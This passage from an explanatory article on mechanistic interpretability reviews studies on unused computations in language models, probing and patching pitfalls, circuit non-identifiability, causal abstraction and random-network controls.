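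The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads that could use their signal are in layers 12 and 13. An inhibition head in layer 12 can't use the output of another head in that layer. The two in layer 13 can, so the layer order leaves few opportunities to use the signal but doesn't make success impossible. The unpatched inhibition heads slightly harmed the model's performance, since patching them improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a network with a second pass might be able to use these heads.

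Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, gave models something close to a second pass. They used queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They removed queries that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it already gave "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is". To study failures, they kept queries that the model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own. This left 202 to 595 failures for each of six Llama and Pythia models.

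To see whether the models had found the intermediate answer, the researchers used Patchscopes, which copies a vector from the query into a different prompt and leads the model to describe what the vector represents. At the end of the word "Imagine", they recovered the intermediate answer in 41% to 78% of failed queries, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 75% of successful ones. The models therefore often complete the first step even when they fail.

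Biran and colleagues propose that the first step sometimes finishes so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second. The timing measurements only partly support this. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed queries and at layer 8.9 in successful ones. It also appeared later in failed queries in three other models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two.

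Back-patching tests the idea more directly. The researchers recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, then ran the same prompt again and inserted that vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This let the earlier layers process a result that is normally computed only after they have run. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position.

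These figures count a query as repaired if *any* pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right name by accident, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. The attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration of how much searching over many pairs can inflate the result. A good control would apply the same search to queries where the model doesn't know the second fact. Moving a vector shouldn't help there, so the success rate would show how often the search finds the right name by luck.

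The 100% figure for queries that the models already answered correctly has the same weakness. It means that at least one pair of layers preserved each right answer, not that back-patching is harmless. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to run a model, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones. They expect chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps, to be far more effective. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text and available to the earliest layers.

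### A sum that the model doesn't check

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a clearer separation between performing a computation and using it. They asked four models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, to judge whether worked solutions to short word problems were valid. Each solution contained an equation and a conclusion, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."

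The researchers put an error in the equation, in the conclusion or in both. A model got a pair right only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted its correct counterpart. When the error was only in the equation, Qwen-2.5-1.5B got 60.5% of pairs right and the other models got 88% to 99%. But when both places contained the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen got only 12.4% right, mostly because it accepted the wrong solutions. These errors were also hard for the other models to detect.

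All four models could do the sums, predicting the correct result 100% of the time at the point in each prompt where it belongs. Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time, and every result, right or wrong, was between 10 and 19, so the first digit was always 1. After "5 + 8 = 1", it would therefore predict "3", then process the "6" that followed and still label the solution valid.

So the model performs the addition and uses it to predict the next digit, but doesn't use it to judge the solution. A model can use a computation for one output and not for another, even within a single prompt.

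Circuit analysis suggested that the model misses these errors because of attention heads in the lower to middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads. These heads respond when the digits in the equation match those in the conclusion, even if both contain the same wrong number. To test whether the heads control the judgement, the researchers replaced the activations of six of them with activations from a prompt where only the equation was wrong. Qwen then detected far more of the matching errors. As a control, the researchers also patched six random heads.

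The addition happens in higher layers. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could recover the correct sum only there, after the consistency heads had made their comparison. The researchers therefore took Qwen's layer 22 activation at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the layer 1 activation at the second digit. They report an improvement of about 81%, probably in percentage points, which would mean accuracy rose to about 93%. Accuracy on prompts with an error only in the equation did not fall markedly.

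This is better evidence of an unused computation than the back-patching results, because the researchers used one fixed pair of layers rather than counting a success whenever any pair worked. If they changed both prompts in each pair, the scoring also strengthens the evidence, because an intervention that made the model reject everything would get no pairs right. Even so, the repair may work without making the model check the sum. The added vector probably carries the correct second digit, so it could give the existing consistency heads the computed result to compare, creating a mismatch for them to detect.

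The evidence is also limited to single-digit additions in small models. The circuit-finding method only approximates the effect of patching, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to find complete circuits.

### What a probe can read

A probe learns to predict some property, such as a sum or a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If it does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may never use that information. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore combined their probe with an intervention.

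*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) showed that models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties even when the task didn't require them. Some of this information came from the word representations the models started with. In controlled tests, probes could recover properties well above chance even when the researchers had distributed them in the data as random noise.

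A probe can also do some of the computation itself. If a vector contains 5 and 8 separately, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to output 13, and researchers might then credit the model with an addition that only the probe performs. Using a linear probe reduces this risk. Bertolazzi and colleagues' comparison between layers helps too, because a probe that did the addition itself should succeed as soon as both numbers are available. (In the lowest layers they may not yet have reached the position that the probe reads.)

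*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) proposed a way to test whether a model uses information about a property. The test removes that information from the model's representation and measures how its predictions change. If the property matters, the predictions should get worse. The paper found that high probing accuracy did not mean that a model used the information for its main task. Hanna and colleagues followed the same logic when they tried to erase the start year from GPT-2's attention heads.

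Erasing one property can damage others that correlate with it, which makes the erased property look more important than it is. If the method removes only what a linear probe can read, the model may still recover the property in another way, so a small effect doesn't prove that the property is unused.

### Patching a dormant path

An intervention that changes the answer can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this for patches that replace only one direction in an activation instead of the whole activation. Such a patch can change the output as if the model used a feature in that direction, when the patch has actually activated a normally dormant path.

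Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if John is the repeated name and −1 if Mary is, but later layers do not use it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on both prompts, so the two activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

Patching either coordinate by itself from the John prompt into the Mary prompt does nothing. The first has no effect on later layers, and the second is the same in both prompts. But suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1)/√2. The John prompt has the value 1/√2 in this direction and the Mary prompt has −1/√2. Replacing one value with the other adds (1, 1) to the Mary activation:

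(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. Patching in the opposite direction would make the coordinate −1, and the output would then follow the repeated name perfectly, even though the unpatched model doesn't use this activation to track the name.

Replacing the whole activation would have revealed the problem, since (1, 0) has the same effect on the output as (−1, 0). If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the entire component, a dormant path may be responsible. Makelov and colleagues found examples in IOI and in factual recall. They don't reject the method altogether, and they give an IOI example where earlier circuit analysis supports the direction they patched.

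Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this conclusion in a reply. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so the proposed test can reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The reply gives a good reason not to dismiss a direction merely because part of it has no effect downstream. But the possibility illustrated by the two-coordinate example remains. A successful patch shows only that a direction can control the output, so it takes further evidence to show that the model uses the direction this way when nobody intervenes.

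The same applies to the repairs described above. Forcing a head to attend to particular words, or moving a vector to an earlier layer, may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. A successful repair is evidence of what the parts can do under those conditions, but not evidence that the model normally uses them that way.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence may still know the grammar it requires. *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies this distinction to language models and argues that researchers too readily treat failure as a lack of competence, overlooking auxiliary factors that can make a competent model fail.

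The experiments above suggest several such factors. In modular addition, a memorised solution interferes with the general one. In the two-step queries, the model may run out of suitable layers. The format of a question can also matter, as when models solve sums written in digits but not in words. In each case, a failed test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than it first appears.

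But the argument is easy to abuse. If removing the proposed auxiliary factor doesn't fix the model's failure, a defender can propose another, and no number of failures would refute the claim that the model has the ability. Without a successful repair, the claim can't be tested. It may still be true, but the failure gives no reason to believe it.

A repair also has to leave the model something to do. Inserting the right answer into the last layer would make any model appear competent at any task. The repairs in these studies differ in how much help they provide:

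- Nanda and colleagues removed everything except frequencies that they had identified in the finished network. They did not supply the answers to individual sums.
- Merullo and colleagues had to know which colours were wrong on each prompt.
- Biran and colleagues inserted only what the model had computed from the same prompt, but they used the right answer to decide whether any of the many attempts had worked.
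- Bertolazzi and colleagues also used the model's own result, with the same layers and positions throughout. However, they moved it to a place where an existing check could use it.

All four provide evidence that the models contain useful parts of the computation, but none shows that an unaided model could have answered correctly on the prompts it failed. To strengthen the case for competence, researchers could choose a repair on one set of prompts and test it on another. They could also try it on a model or a question for which a necessary fact is missing. If the repair works equally well without that fact, the researchers have probably supplied the ability themselves.

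### From "performs" to "uses here"

The order of the tests matters, because an effect on the output is hard to interpret until researchers know what the part computes.

1. **Performs:** Start with prompts the model can solve, or with a later checkpoint that succeeds. Change the operands that reach the part and check that its output changes to the result the computation predicts. Also check that the part isn't merely passing the operands on. A probe can suggest where to look, but it can't complete this step.
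2. **Uses:** On the same kind of prompt, replace the part's output with one that represents a different result. The model's answer should change to match. Then ablate the part and compare the damage with that from similar parts. If little happens, ablate possible backups as well, since self-repair can hide dependence.
3. **Uses here:** Repeat the intervention on the prompt in question, for the particular output that needs explaining. An average over other prompts isn't enough. If the answer changes as predicted, the model uses the computation here, even if the answer is wrong for the task.

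If the answer doesn't change even with the backups disabled, researchers should check whether the part produces the right result on that prompt. If the part does, the model has computed something this answer doesn't use. If it doesn't, they can supply the missing input. A correct result would then show that the part can perform the computation in this context, and the model's answer would show whether later parts can use that result.

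## Formal results: what the tests cannot settle

The tests described so far check one proposed explanation at a time, so more than one circuit can pass them all. Makou and colleagues, for example, found largely interchangeable circuits in Pythia models. Nobody can try every alternative in a language model, but it is possible in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether the usual criteria single out one explanation.

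The term identifiability comes from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the data and the assumptions. If all you know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, neither is identifiable. An explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. In the first, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and work out what its parts compute, as in the IOI and greater-than studies. In the second, they write down a candidate algorithm and search the network for parts that behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps.

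They tried both on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They had trained it to compute XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

The circuit-first strategy began by running every possible subgraph by itself and keeping the 85 that always gave the right answer. The next step was to try to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. A labelling is valid if every gate gives the right value for the labels that feed into it. The circuits had 45,543 valid labellings in total, an average of 536 each.

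The algorithm-first strategy was tested with only two formulas for XOR. In total, 159 ways of placing the formulas' intermediate steps in the network passed the causal test perfectly, including some for each formula.

In an appendix, the researchers describe a second XOR network with 59 perfect circuits. One of these circuits has 24 valid labellings, so a single circuit can have several readings. The table below shows a neuron in that circuit's second hidden layer, with the order of its activations worked out from the thresholds the researchers list.

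| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Label with threshold 0.777 | Label with threshold 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | below 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | between 0.777 and 0.987 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | above 0.987 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron detects that the inputs aren't both 1. In one labelling with this threshold, the output neuron ignores this neuron and negates the neighbouring one, which detects that the inputs are equal. With the higher threshold, the neuron already computes XOR, and in some labellings the output neuron copies it. The weights and activations are identical in both cases.

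Patching this neuron alone could help to choose between these two labellings. The first implies that the output would stay the same, and the second implies that it would change. If the output depends on both neurons, neither labelling is right, although other labellings on the list use both. Checking the labels against activations from normal runs can't show which neurons the output depends on.

The algorithm-first strategy does use interventions, but it didn't produce a unique answer either. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four could be placed perfectly in this network, in 12 ways altogether. These formulas don't all differ in substance. One combines "not both" with "at least one", and another combines "both" with "neither", which encodes the same information in the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped.

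The ambiguity about location is more serious. The "at least one" step could be in the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer. Each placement passes the causal test but leaves out a neuron that controls the output according to the other placement. The test doesn't penalise such omissions, but a completeness test like Wang and colleagues' might. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation excludes.

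### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one valid labelling, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

These counts are high partly because the task is simple. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise that the researchers added. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection also counts as another perfect circuit. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

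They also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have only three neurons each before the single output, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, any of these could continue it, so the whole network would have at least 3,209. This shows that a larger network can have many valid circuits, but it is weak evidence about language models because the researchers chose a network with very narrow final layers. They acknowledge this limitation and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

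### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues think this depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to predict or control the network, several explanations may serve equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If researchers want a unique explanation, for example because they feel they haven't understood the network without one, the current criteria aren't strict enough. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter causal criteria and validating each explanation in several complementary ways.

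The comparison with mechanics fits only some of the cases. No experiment can distinguish the two formulations of mechanics, but the two labellings of the XOR circuit predict different results when someone changes a neuron. More experiments might therefore remove much of the ambiguity, though it is not known how much would remain.

### Causal abstraction

The causal test in the algorithm-first strategy comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For IOI, one candidate algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other person. Researchers test it as follows:

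1. They choose a base prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a source prompt in which the second person is the giver, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to".
2. They run the algorithm on the base prompt but set its variable to the value from the source prompt. The algorithm now treats Mary as the giver and outputs "John".
3. They run the network on the base prompt and replace the part that supposedly holds this variable with its value from the source prompt.
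4. They check whether the network also answers "John".

The share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

To carry out the third step, researchers need to know which part of the network holds the variable. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. The simplest map leaves the activations as they are, so each coordinate is a neuron. With a linear map, researchers can also find a variable spread over many neurons, as long as the variable lies along fixed directions. They usually train the linear map to maximise the IIA. But the theory doesn't require the map to be linear, and networks may well encode some information nonlinearly.

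Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit on the map, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms that solve the same task. Under their assumptions, *any* algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer can lead to every possible answer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps.

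The proof works because a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm itself. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the map can recover the input from the activation and compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. It can then output an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the required answer, regardless of how the network solves the task.

### Matching an algorithm to a model that can't do the task

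The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that IIA can be high even when it doesn't. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI, using small reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the researchers could match the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size and, less accurately, to the trained models that fail at IOI.

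In the largest model, accuracy on IOI began to improve only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before the first step. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely and approached 100% only at the end. This suggests that the linear map was mostly detecting something the model had learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

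Under the formal definition that Sutter and colleagues use, a model that fails the task does not implement the algorithm, because the two must give the same answers when nobody intervenes. IIA measures agreement only under interventions, so even a perfect IIA can't replace a check that the model solves the task. An IIA well above the model's own accuracy is a sign that the map is computing part of the answer, just as a powerful probe can add two numbers that the model has only stored.

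Checking solvability excludes these false matches but doesn't identify the right algorithm, because the theorem is about networks that solve the task. Identifying the right algorithm also requires limits on the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map if there is reason to think the model encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

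Testing on new inputs can also help. When the names in the test prompts differed from those used to train the map, IIA was low, so the map had evidently learned about particular names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn one that generalises. In another experiment, where the network compared pairs of vectors, even a complex map failed to match one of three algorithms to the network, and IIA was around 50%. The researchers attribute this to the map being too small.

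### Controls on untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and with that many tests some will match by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of unrelated data would give about 50 false positives.

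*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its main demonstration, researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The paper acknowledges that a correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network can pass on information about the words it receives, but that information isn't evidence that the network has learned to judge reviews.

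The proposed control is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights and count a finding only if the trained network scores clearly higher than the copies, since chance is too low a baseline. Twenty copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, because the lowest possible p-value with B copies is 1/(B + 1). Sutter and colleagues' most complex map would fail this control on IOI, since it scores about as well on an untrained Pythia model as on a trained one.

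The control is harder to apply to a circuit's faithfulness. An untrained model hardly prefers "Mary" to "John", so the formula would divide by a number close to zero. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the circuit with random circuits in the trained model, as Shi and colleagues did. They can also randomise only one block of the network or use a checkpoint from early in training.

Passing the control is good evidence that a result depends on training, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the control a low bar and treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem. It defines the error of an explanation e as

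L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here a question could be "what happens to the output if we ablate these heads?", and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error. Explanations that differ only in certain ways, such as by a rotation of the coordinates, count as the same. If at least one explanation gets every question right, removing questions can't reduce the number that do. Presumably, neither can removing inputs. Narrowing the scope of a claim therefore makes it safer, but also makes it less likely that only one circuit fits.

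Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose that when explanations fit equally well, researchers choose between them by explanatory virtues such as simplicity, as scientists in other fields do. This can rule out many needlessly complicated explanations, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* objects that more than one may remain. In the XOR network, for example, the "at least one" step can be in either of two neurons, and the formula is equally simple either way.

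### Axioms for checking every step

A high IIA shows that the outputs match under intervention, but it doesn't directly compare the network's intermediate states with the algorithm's. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose four axioms that cover both outputs and intermediate states. They divide the model and its interpretation into the same number of steps. An abstraction function, α, translates the model's activations into the interpretation's symbols, and a concretisation function, γ, translates symbols back into activations.

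| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The symbols read from the model after its first i steps, and those the interpretation produces after its own first i steps |
| 2. Component equivalence | The same, except that the interpretation performs only step i, starting from the symbols read from the model just before it |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The model's answer before and after the interpretation replaces its first i steps |
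| 4. Component replaceability | The model's answer before and after the interpretation replaces only step i |

Each axiom must hold for every step on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a stated distribution. Researchers estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs, and can put a confidence interval on it.

Axioms 1 and 3 are needed because small errors can accumulate. If an interpretation has ten steps and each fails on a different 2% of inputs, every step looks accurate, but the whole chain could fail on 20%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the modular addition algorithm resembles Axioms 2 and 4 but doesn't include Axioms 1 and 3, and therefore chose that network as one of their two case studies.

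The other model is a small transformer they trained on 2-SAT, a problem in logic. The model receives a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)" and has to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes it true. In their interpretation, the first of the model's two blocks identifies the clauses, and the second tries the possible assignments. They report that both interpretations satisfy the axioms.

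The 2-SAT result covers only formulas with ten clauses and at most five variables. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, but 30 variables have over a billion, so a model of this size couldn't use the same method on them.

The four axioms don't limit how complex α and γ can be, so they have the same weakness as causal abstraction. If every input leaves a distinct activation, α could identify the input and run the proposed interpretation on it. Axioms 1 and 2 would then hold for any interpretation. Axioms 3 and 4 would hold for any interpretation that gives the same answers as the model, because γ could return the activation from another input that produces the same symbols. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

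### What the formal methods check

None of these methods checks all three of the conditions that a circuit claim needs.

| Method | Solvability | Consistent behaviour | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | Not checked, although the theorem assumes it | Not checked without intervention | Only the kinds of input tested |
| Random-network control | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked, but the paper also asks researchers to state it |
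| Palumbo and colleagues' axioms | Not checked, since the test inputs need no right answers | Checked, because the interpretation has to predict the model's answers | Stated as an input distribution |
| Explanatory virtues | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked by simplicity alone |

The axioms can therefore validate an account of a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that always picks the repeated name in IOI, without showing that the model's answers are wrong.

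### Which claims survive

A claim of causal dependence can be true even if more than one circuit explains the behaviour. If patching a head changes the model's answer on a set of prompts, that remains true however many other circuits would pass a faithfulness test.

Researchers can also test predictions about new inputs without knowing whether other explanations exist. A successful prediction supports every explanation that makes it, so the most useful inputs are those for which the explanations predict different results. The new names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment served this purpose, since a map that identified a real variable should have worked on them too.

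The claim to have found *the* circuit is usually not justified. Méloux and colleagues list several well-known papers that use this wording, including the IOI study, although none states uniqueness as an assumption. "A circuit" would be more accurate unless the researchers have searched for alternatives and ruled them out. If several circuits remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set instead of choosing one arbitrarily. The components they all share are then the best candidates for necessary parts of the model.

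A component missing from one valid circuit may belong to another, so its absence from the first is not evidence that the model doesn't use it.
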